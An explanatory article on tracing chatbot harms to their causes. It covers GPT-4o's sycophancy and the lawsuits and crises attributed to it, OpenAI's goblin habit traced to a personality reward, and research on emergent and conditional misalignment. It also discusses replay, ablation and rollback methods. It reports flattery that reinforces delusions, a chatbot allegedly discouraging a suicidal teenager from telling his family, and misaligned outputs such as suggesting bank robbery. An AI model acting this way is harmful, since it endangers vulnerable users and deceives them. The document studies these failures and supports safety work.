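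OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. As a result, OpenAI could not tell whether those emails came from a few unusual people or from only some of a larger group. It also could not later measure how much the risk fell when GG replaced HH.

### Measuring sycophancy in GPT-4o and its successors

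The later measurements compare newer models with versions of GPT-4o other than the withdrawn update, but they still show whether OpenAI reduced the underlying tendency.

OpenAI addressed sycophancy directly in training GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. It had the model respond to conversations typical of real use, scored each response for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from an offline test on fixed messages that could draw out a bad response, and from an early measurement on random samples of replies to real users.

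| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | Sycophantic replies in real use, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Latest GPT-4o | 0.145 | |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 | 69% fewer for free users, 75% fewer for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 | Not reported |

The measurement in real use is more informative because it covers what people asked. But OpenAI gave only the relative fall, so readers cannot tell whether sycophancy dropped from 20% of replies to about 6% or from 2% to about 0.6%. Relying on these scores also risks repeating the mistake of the A/B test, because a model trained to do well on a sycophancy score should do well on similar scores, including in ways that a human judge would not consider an improvement.

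In an independent study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. They wrote 14 opening messages on subjects such as conspiracy theories, delusions of grandeur and pseudoscience, and used each one with both models, through both the ChatGPT website and the API. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user. Two research assistants graded every reply for four kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy and reinforcement of delusions, and four kinds of good behaviour, such as pushing back, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

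On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, but GPT-5 was still sycophantic and seldom pushed back. The graders agreed only moderately on individual replies (correlation 0.41), but the main results held whichever grader's scores the researchers used.

Whether Kirgis and colleagues used the API or the website made nearly as much difference as which model they tested. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, where it was 40 times as likely to refer the user to outside help. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. When they retested one API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed. Most published tests use the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate, so their figures for GPT-4o may not describe what ordinary users saw. Kirgis and colleagues also used ChatGPT's temporary chats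 to stop one conversation from influencing the next, so their results do not show any effect of memory.

Other comparisons had similar results. *SimAI* (2026) simulated long conversations with 42 vulnerable users and gave GPT-4o a higher overall risk score than Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. Digital Trends mentions a study by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. It also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage dependence.

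*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) seems to conflict with these results. It measured how far models support a person's side of a decision. Every model gave more arguments for the person's view than against it, with no significant trend among models released since 2024. The results probably differ because the studies counted different things. A model can stop endorsing delusions and still lean towards the user in an ordinary disagreement. The trend also combines many companies' models, so it could hide an improvement at one of them.

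Sycophancy also varies with the subject of the conversation. In an Anthropic study quoted by Willison (2026), a classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

### Lawsuits and the harm attributed to GPT-4o

HH was live for about five days. Most of the serious harm people attribute to GPT-4o involves much longer periods, so the April update can account for at most a small part of it.

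In the best-known case, Adam Raine, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and, near the end, gave him instructions for a noose. He died on 11 April. His parents sued OpenAI in August, according to PolitiFact. Whatever a court decides about ChatGPT's role in his death, HH played no part, because OpenAI released it two weeks after he died. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a different fault from the one it had diagnosed in May.

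Seven more suits followed in November. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers*, describes the one concerning Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old from Wisconsin. ChatGPT had praised his theory of faster-than-light travel as one of the most robust ever proposed, and the suit alleges that this helped push him into a psychotic episode. The reply closely resembles the flattery of April, but we can't tell from this which version wrote it, because GG was sycophantic too.

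Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. A later Wall Street Journal report, summarised by Digital Trends, linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, though some cases involved models other than GPT-4o.

These cases do not show how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT. Before the April update, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people for a month as they used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

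People also disagree about how many users are at risk. Altman has referred to "a very small percentage" in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the problem, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people could be prone to delusional thinking. The two estimates do not directly conflict, since being prone to delusions is much more common than having a crisis. But the higher figure means that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users regularly talks to many people for whom constant agreement is risky.

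To attribute a particular injury to HH, an investigator would need a transcript dated between 24 and 29 April, and would then have to give the same conversation to HH and GG many times and compare the replies. Outsiders cannot run this comparison. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that the most recent fixed copy of GPT-4o available to developers dates from November 2024, before either version.

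OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users objected. Many of them found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The same user preference that had helped HH win its A/B test now hurt GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to flatter less. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from regular use in ChatGPT in February 2026, 641 days after its release.

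## Tracing a behaviour to one reward signal: goblins in ChatGPT

On 29 April 2026, OpenAI explained why ChatGPT had started comparing things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins". The output was harmless, but OpenAI's explanation is the fullest public example of a company tracing a rare output to one reward signal in training.

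### From a complaint about tone to a word count

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for specific verbal tics, which are easier to count than overfamiliarity. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

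OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It has not published the underlying rate, and 2.75 times a tiny rate is still tiny. The timing pointed to GPT-5.1, but a new model differs from the old one in many ways, and OpenAI says the habit may have started earlier. A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

This time it found that the creatures clustered in conversations with users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Choosing it added a system prompt that described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to undercut pretension with playful language. With 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", Nerdy had 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 times the average number of mentions per response, while all other traffic had 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 times the average. The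 ratio between them is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly. That seems right, but three other things could have contributed to the 78. The prompt asked for whimsy, training may have taught the model to answer that prompt with creatures, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. Sending identical questions with and without the Nerdy prompt would have removed the effect of differences in what users talk about. Repeating this with an older model would have helped to separate the effect of the prompt's wording from that of training.

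Based on the same figures, if OpenAI had withdrawn the Nerdy personality and given its users ordinary ChatGPT instead, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. The remaining third came from users who had not selected Nerdy.

### The reward that favoured creatures

Mentions had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions. In reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses reward signals, a model writes many responses to each task. OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. Comparing within a task matters because a task about fantasy novels would produce more goblins whatever the reward.

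The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out in the audit, scoring the creature responses higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI did not say how many datasets there were. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring the creatures in 16. If the reward had no real preference and each dataset were a coin toss, it would favour them in 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. Checking 20 unrelated reward signals would give nearly a one in four chance of finding at least one such result. But OpenAI already had reason to suspect Nerdy from real users' conversations, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

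The percentage also gives only the direction of the preference, not its size. A small preference can be enough. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the standard formula for where this kind of training leads if it runs to its ideal end:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

π₀(y | x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x before training, π\* is the probability afterwards, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply with a goblin scores 0.1 higher than an equally good reply without one, and that β is 0.05. Ideal training would then multiply the odds of the goblin reply, relative to the other, by e², or about 7.4. Real training usually stops short of that. Nobody reading a few scored responses would have noticed a gap of 0.1.

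The reward may have favoured playfulness rather than the creatures themselves, if goblins were simply common in playful responses. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in each response and scoring the response again, but it did not report doing so. It later found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tic words, which suggests that the reward favoured something broader than goblins.

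### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out why goblins appeared elsewhere, it tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

If both rates triple, their ratio stays the same. The habit might rise from 1% to 3% of responses with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.013% to 0.038% without it. In a snapshot of users' conversations, it could therefore look confined to Nerdy while it was spreading to everyone.

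OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. The parallel rise is good evidence for this. However, the same training also used other reward signals, and one that slightly favoured creatures in every context would also have raised both rates together. The audit counts against that alternative, since the Nerdy reward stood out from the others.

Transfer of this kind is common, and an experiment motivated partly by the goblins shows that its extent depends on the prompt used in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two small open models, each to show one of four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. They then tested the resulting 120 models under other prompts. When they trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56% of replies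 under that prompt and 39% under others.

A behaviour was more confined to its training prompt when that prompt made the model's internal state less like its default. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that all of a model's personas share a default persona, and that training under a prompt that keeps the model close to its default alters this shared part.

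On this account, a distinctive prompt like Nerdy should have limited the habit's spread fairly well. In one comparison, models trained to mention goblins under a "playful mentor" prompt did so 62 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding, because a small rate under other prompts can triple and still leave a large gap. The experiment trained much smaller models on example answers instead of rewards, so it supports the general idea of transfer more than OpenAI's particular case.

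Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy that penalises the model during training for changing its answers under the default prompt. It cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39% to about 4% without reducing them under the training prompt. A company might use a similar method to give a chatbot an optional quirky personality without affecting its answers when that personality is off.

### The loop through training data, and why GPT-5.5 inherited the habit

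Training on the model's own responses may also have made goblins more common. Companies often reuse such responses as example answers in post-training, a step called supervised fine-tuning. According to OpenAI, the reward made playful responses more common, some of these contained creatures, and some of those became training examples. A model trained on them mentioned creatures more readily, so its responses supplied more such examples.

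Once the loop starts, the habit can spread without the original prompt. Training on an example answer that mentions a goblin teaches the model the habit in whatever context OpenAI uses that answer. The growth can also compound. If each round of training doubled the rate of goblin mentions, three rounds would multiply it by eight.

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, mentions of goblins and gremlins dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, yet it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI left Nerdy out of the comparison. Retiring a personality removes its prompt but doesn't change the model's weights or training data. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. It searched the model's fine-tuning examples and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It has not said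 how much of the increase came from those examples and how much from rewards.

OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, when the quickest remedy was to add an instruction to the prompt. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the Codex prompt that OpenAI posted on GitHub. It forbade mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The day before OpenAI published its explanation, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, correctly inferred that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot, since companies usually keep such prompts short. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces his post.

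OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so outsiders can see how the model behaves without it. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words. If the next models don't mention goblins, that alone won't show which of the two measures worked.

### What a retraining experiment adds

Most of OpenAI's evidence is correlational, though careful. The word count and the clustering come from observing ordinary use. The reward audit compares responses to the same task, which rules out more alternative explanations. Retiring Nerdy was an intervention, and the drop that followed shows that the prompt made the model mention goblins more often, but not where the model learned to do so. To find that out, OpenAI would have to train the same model again without the reward and count how often it mentions goblins. It has not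 reported doing this, perhaps because the answer was not worth the cost of a training run.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, ran such an experiment on a harmful fault in OLMo 2, an open model whose developer releases the training data and intermediate versions. After one stage of post-training, 7.6% of the model's replies to a certain kind of harmful request complied with it, while the version before that stage almost never complied. The requests contained an innocuous detail that standard safety tests leave out, so those tests missed the problem.

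That stage had used 378,341 pairs of replies, each with one marked as better. Xiao and Aranguri recorded how the model's internal activity differed between a harmful reply and a harmless one, then looked for training pairs whose better and worse replies differed in a similar way. Many of the closest matches were mislabelled, with a reply that complied with a harmful request marked as better than one that refused. They then changed the data and retrained the model from the earlier version.

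| Change to the training data | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs at random | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 closest matches | 2.9% |
| Swap the labels of 30,000 pairs at random | 5.0% |
| Swap the labels of the 30,000 closest matches | 1.7% |
| Remove all pairs from the four most suspect source models | 1.2% |

The random rows make this convincing. Removing 30,000 pairs at random did little, so the choice of pairs mattered. Swapping labels at random noticeably reduced harm, so part of the larger drop after the targeted swap may have little to do with which pairs the method chose. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30, but each row required another training run, so the researchers studied only one harmful behaviour.

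Researchers can run the same kind of test on a reward. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model picked up a trait from a judge model through the judge's scores alone. Removing a component that made up a few per cent of the variation in the reward stopped the transfer, while the rest of the reward still taught the model the required format. An equivalent test for the goblins would remove only the part of the reward that favoured creatures and keep the part that favoured a nerdy style.

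### Why a word is easier to trace than flattery

A plain text search can find "goblin" in millions of responses. The same search works on users' conversations, responses written during training, the fine-tuning data and the outputs of every past model, so OpenAI could count the same words at each step. The counts still needed some judgement, since most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

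Flattery has no marker word like "goblin", and a compliment such as "That's a great plan" may be true. Repeating OpenAI's investigation for sycophancy would therefore require a classifier good enough to label responses at every stage. A blog post, *The goblins are the paperclips*, predicts that the next case of this kind "probably won't be a noun", but GPT-4o's sycophancy had already been such a case a year earlier.

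Bhalla and colleagues compared a habit tied to particular words, mentioning goblins, with broad traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance. They planted traits in a model by rewriting 5% of its training data. The model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers to one set of test prompts. Deleting the offending words from the training data worked less well for the broad traits, because no particular words define them. The methods that worked better for those traits adjusted the reward, the prompt or the model's internal activity during training.

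### Looking inside the model

When text search fails, investigators can look for a change in the model itself. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly in general. Training on insecure code, for example, led models to praise Hitler. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. OpenAI's o3-mini also became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

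To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They gave GPT-4o the same 44 prompts before and after the bad training and, out of 2.1 million features, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then tested each one by steering, which means artificially raising or lowering a feature while the model writes. Ten features had strong effects. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it made the badly trained versions behave better.

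Steering is a controlled experiment because it changes only the feature and keeps the prompt and weights the same. It shows which part of the model produces the behaviour, but not which training examples or rewards altered that part.

The toxic persona feature may also give early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the team's tests found no misaligned replies. Misaligned replies appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case, because they already knew the bad behaviour, could provoke it readily, and were comparing models separated by one brief, narrow piece of training. An update like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025 changes many things at once, and most of the features that shift will be unrelated to the fault.

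Two of the same researchers later developed a method that needs only one model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, collect good and bad replies from the model to the same prompt and estimate how much each feature contributed to the bad one. The estimate for a feature is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where d is the feature's direction in the model's internal activity, a is the activity on the prompt, ā is the average activity over many prompts, and g measures how quickly a change in activity makes the reply less likely. The result is large only if the feature was unusually active and its activity made that reply more likely. The method found more features that affected the behaviour than a simple comparison of two models did.

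One of their two test cases was a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have, a fault close to GPT-4o's. The method used 148 pairs of replies to identify a feature linked to provocative, over-the-top language. The same feature ranked first in their other case, a model trained on bad health advice. Steering with it increased undesirable validation by 40% and misalignment by 53%. The shared feature is surprising because flattery and malice look like opposite faults, and it suggests that tests for one might sometimes detect the other.

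*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the feature comparison on four other models, all open, and confirmed parts of this account. Steering a single feature produced misaligned replies up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after the bad training. Steering randomly chosen features had almost no effect. However, the features that had changed most were not the ones with the strongest effects, so an investigator who looked only at the changes could easily have blamed the wrong feature.

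Vetter and colleagues then tried to find the origin of the features by searching a million web pages for text that activated them. They found stories about villains, domination and cruelty. Training models on those pages did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same material produced misaligned answers in up to 10% of replies. The researchers had found related text but had not shown that it was the cause. They could not check whether the four models had seen those pages, because the companies behind the models have not published their training data.

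Researchers can also work forwards, from the data to the behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues examined a public set of preferred and rejected replies before training a model on it, and predicted which features would become more common. Their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what changed overall, but only 58% for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt. Those behaviours are the most likely source of rare harm, and the relevant prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data. The researchers predicted that the model would learn to flatter people who proposed speculative theories of physics, and it did. They then tried to prevent this during training. Flattery fell on average, but by too little to rule out chance, possibly because the model's sycophancy about physics was linked to its existing general sycophancy.

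## Testing whether the suspected change is the cause

Release dates, complaint patterns and searches of training data can make a change look suspicious. To show that it causes the harm, engineers have to vary it while keeping everything else the same. They can replay the harmful conversations, remove parts of the change one at a time (ablation), swap old and new components, or return the whole service to the old version (rollback).

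*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) proposes comparing the last version of a model before its behaviour shifted with the first version after. A difference counts as a shift only if it exceeds a chosen threshold, which is 10 percentage points in the paper's worked example. That threshold would be far too high for a rare harm. In the earlier invented example, a trigger context makes up 0.2% of conversations, and an update raises the chance of harm there from 0.5% to 5%. The rise is 4.5 points in the trigger context but only 0.009 points across all conversations.

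### Replaying the conversations

In a replay, an engineer sends a recorded conversation to the model many times and counts the harmful replies. Replaying it only on the new version shows that the fault is real and how often that conversation triggers it, but the old version might have done the same. Sending identical conversations to both versions holds the context fixed, which live traffic never does. A clear difference in the rate of harmful replies must then come from a change between the versions, though the replay doesn't show which part of the release caused it.

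The choice of conversations can bias the result. If an update made some conversations worse and others better, a set drawn from complaints will contain mostly the ones it made worse. The engineer therefore also needs ordinary conversations from the same trigger context.

Replaying long conversations poses another problem because the transcript includes the faulty version's earlier replies. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which three harmful actions had already been taken, and asked them to choose the next action. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose a harmful action, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 48% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 76%. If a company's old version behaves like DeepSeek or Gemini, it may continue harm that the new version started, and the engineer could wrongly conclude that the update wasn't the cause.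 Starting the replay just before the first bad reply avoids this, but someone then has to play the user for the rest of the conversation.

### Why a replay can miss a real fault

The simplest reason that replays can fail to reproduce the harm is chance. If a conversation produces a harmful reply 5% of the time, 20 replays will all look fine 36% of the time. It takes 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once.

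Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperature settings (which control how much chance affects the choice of words). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts on different tries, such as a refusal on one and partial compliance on another. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word, reduces this variation but is a poor way to look for rare harm, because if 5% of replies are harmful, the most likely reply is usually harmless.

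Even at temperature zero, identical requests can get different replies because computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant figures, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 if the computer adds from left to right, but to 1.01 if it adds the two small numbers first. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch while a user's reply still depends on which batch the request lands in. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), considers varying batch sizes the main reason nearly all chatbot services give inconsistent answers.

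Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect of batching on a small model. When they ran the same text alone twice, the model's first choice of next token never changed. In a batch of 32, it changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the two best candidates were almost tied. One different token can change the rest of a reply, so the effect on whole replies is much larger. In a test on maths problems, 53.8% of replies differed somewhere when the model ran them in a batch instead of alone. At some text lengths the effect disappeared, so an engineer who tested only those lengths would have thought the service was repeatable.

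Most differences in wording probably don't matter for tracing harm. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested prefix caching, which reuses stored work on text that several requests share. Turning it on changed the wording of 34% to 47% of replies to maths questions, depending on the model. But only 1.1% to 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and about as many or more went from wrong to right. Investigators should therefore compare how often replies are harmful, not whether the wording matches.

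An exact replay is worth attempting when the suspected change is in the serving software. According to Verma, this requires a record of the software versions, hardware, number format, stored cache and other requests in the batch, and even then an exact match isn't certain. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that 32-bit numbers almost eliminated the variation between hardware set-ups and batch sizes. But replaying with 32-bit numbers could also remove the fault if it depends on 16-bit arithmetic, as Claude's lost tokens did in 2024.

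A saved transcript may also lack things the model saw, such as stored memories, search results or posts that someone has since deleted. Even a small omission can matter. Rodríguez Salgado told models to stay consistent with the history and varied the number of harmful actions in it. GPT-5.5 chose a harmful action at most 3% of the time when the history contained one, but 76% when it contained two. An engineer who replayed a shortened history could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

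Staff may also use a different build from customers, as happened at Anthropic in 2026. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights on several serving programs. One model's maths score varied by 16.6 percentage points between programs, and its vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training varied by 8.9 points.

The service can also change between the original conversation and the replay. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), the same version of GPT-4o answered "Yes" to the same moral question 30.3% of the time on 5 March and 14% on 14 March, although the rate was stable within each session. A change to OpenAI's safety filters or other serving software is one plausible explanation. Running the old and new versions side by side on the same day avoids this problem.

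### How many conversations a comparison needs

The usual standards are 5% significance and 80% power. The first means that two identical versions would appear to differ only 5% of the time, and the second that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. If the two harm rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

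The table applies this to the earlier example. The second row adds a background rate of 1 in 10,000 outside the trigger context.

| Conversations sampled | Old harm rate | New harm rate | Needed per version | Harmful ones expected (old, new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 106,000 | 1, 11 |
| All, with background harm | 1.1 in 10,000 | 2.0 in 10,000 | About 300,000 | 33, 60 |
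| Trigger context only | 0.5% | 5% | About 200 | 1, 10 |

The first and last tests rest on almost the same number of harmful conversations, but they differ by the roughly 100,000 harmless ones that someone has to check in each version to find them. A service with 100 million conversations a day produces that many in about a minute and a half, so labelling them is harder than collecting them. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would produce about 106 false alarms per version, far more than the 1 and 11 real cases. A sample of 200 conversations from each version is small enough for people to read.

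Most of the effort therefore goes into finding the trigger context. Even a rough guess greatly reduces the sample needed. If only a tenth of the sampled conversations belong to the trigger context, the test needs about 2,100 conversations per version, a fiftieth of what a sample of all traffic would need. The conversations have to be different from one another, because 200 replays of one transcript measure only the risk in that transcript.

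### Ablation

Once engineers know that a release causes harm, ablation, or removing parts of the release, can show which parts matter. If removing one part lowers the harm rate, the harm depended on that part while the others were in place, though the part might be harmless alone. When Anthropic removed a length limit from Claude Code's prompt, a test score improved, but Anthropic wrote that the limit had done damage "in combination with other prompt changes".

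Removing one part at a time can also lead the engineer to rule out parts that are responsible. Suppose either of two new prompt lines is enough to raise the chance of harm to 5%. Whichever line the engineer removes, the other keeps the rate at 5%, so the engineer wrongly rules out both. To catch this, the engineer can also start from the old prompt and add the new lines one at a time.

If there are eleven suspect lines, as in xAI's ablations of Grok's prompt, testing each line separately takes 11 removals and 11 additions. Testing all 2,048 combinations, with 200 conversations for each, would take about 400,000 conversations. Even if all eleven lines were harmless, eleven independent tests at the 5% significance level would have a 43% chance of at least one false alarm.

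Separate effects don't always add up to the total difference either. Pape and colleagues used ablation to find out why one model did badly at maths on Ollama, a popular serving program. Ollama was penalising repeated words and adding an extra token at the start of the prompt. Removing the penalty raised the score by 11.67 points, and removing the extra token raised it by 7.35. The sum, 19.02 points, is more than the 16.60-point gap they were trying to explain, so the two effects probably overlap.

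### Swapping weights and prompts

Removing a change made in training requires another training run, but engineers can swap whole components using versions the company already has. If a release changed both the weights and the system prompt, they can run all four combinations of the old and new versions on the same conversations. These invented results show the chance of harm in the trigger context.

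| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| New weights | 0.5% | 5% |

The extra harm appears only when the new weights are combined with the new prompt, so neither change alone is the cause. Restoring either the old prompt or the old weights removes all 4.5 points of extra harm. An engineer who tried only one of these reversions would therefore wrongly attribute the whole increase to the component they restored.

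Statisticians call this an interaction. They measure it by subtracting the new prompt's effect on the old weights from its effect on the new weights:

(5% − 0.5%) − (0.5% − 0.5%) = 4.5 percentage points

If the new prompt added the same amount of harm with either set of weights, the interaction would be zero. Detecting an interaction of 4.5 points takes about 240 conversations for each combination of prompt and weights, or nearly 1,000 in total. If the test detects one, the company could stop the extra harm by restoring either the old prompt or the old weights. The prompt is quicker to restore, but the new weights might still produce harmful outputs with a similar prompt later.

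Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced this pattern in real models. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The trained model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time with no system prompt, but 22.3% of the time when instructed in the system prompt to format its answers as Python code. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, even with that prompt.

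The same researchers tried a prompt containing two of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in July 2025, about telling it "like it is" and reflecting a post's tone. With this prompt, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers, but ordinary GPT-4.1 did not. Such lines can therefore be harmless with one set of weights and harmful with another, and ablating the prompt on a single model could not reveal this. The experiment did not use hateful threads, and it doesn't show that Grok's weights had a similar fault.

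On 12 July 2025, xAI said the fault in Grok was independent of the model. The same day, Elon Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. His comment was a reason to run the old instructions with different weights, which would have shown whether the model mattered. xAI has not reported doing so.

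A prompt can interact with the context in the same way. In Rodríguez Salgado's experiment, GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful action when it had the neutral prompt and a history of three harmful actions. Adding the sentence about consistency to the prompt raised the rate to 96%, but with that sentence and a harmless history, the rate was at most 7%.

Swapping one component can also rule it out as the cause. Removing Claude Code's length limit had about the same effect on Opus 4.6 as on the newer Opus 4.7, so the drop in quality didn't depend on the new weights.

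### Rollback

A rollback tests the change in real traffic and stops the harm if the suspicion is right. When the harm is serious, a company should roll back before it is sure of the cause, and keep the faulty version for the other tests. A company's decision to roll back therefore doesn't show that it has found the cause. Anthropic rolled back code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution and never reproduced the fault in that model.

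A rollback compares the chatbot's behavior on different days, which weakens it as a test because a company in trouble usually does several things at once. KnowTechie reported that in July 2025 xAI deleted posts, temporarily disabled Grok and revised its prompts. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt the night before it began its rollback. If the harm ends after several such measures, any of them could be responsible.

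The mix of conversations changes too. Suppose publicity fades and the trigger context drops from 0.2% of conversations to 0.05%. If the chance of harm in that context is 5%, the overall rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000 without any change to the model. A rollback on that day would seem to have removed three quarters of the harm. Companies also tend to roll back when complaints peak, and an unusually high count is likely to fall anyway.

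Deleting a bot's harmful replies from a public network removes examples that outsiders would have counted and text that the bot might have drawn on in later replies. The measured and true rates of harmful replies can therefore both fall even if nobody has fixed the model.

If harm continues after a rollback, the change may still be the cause, because the bad replies may remain in users' conversation histories, in search results or in the training data for the next model. For example, ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins after OpenAI retired the personality that had encouraged it to.

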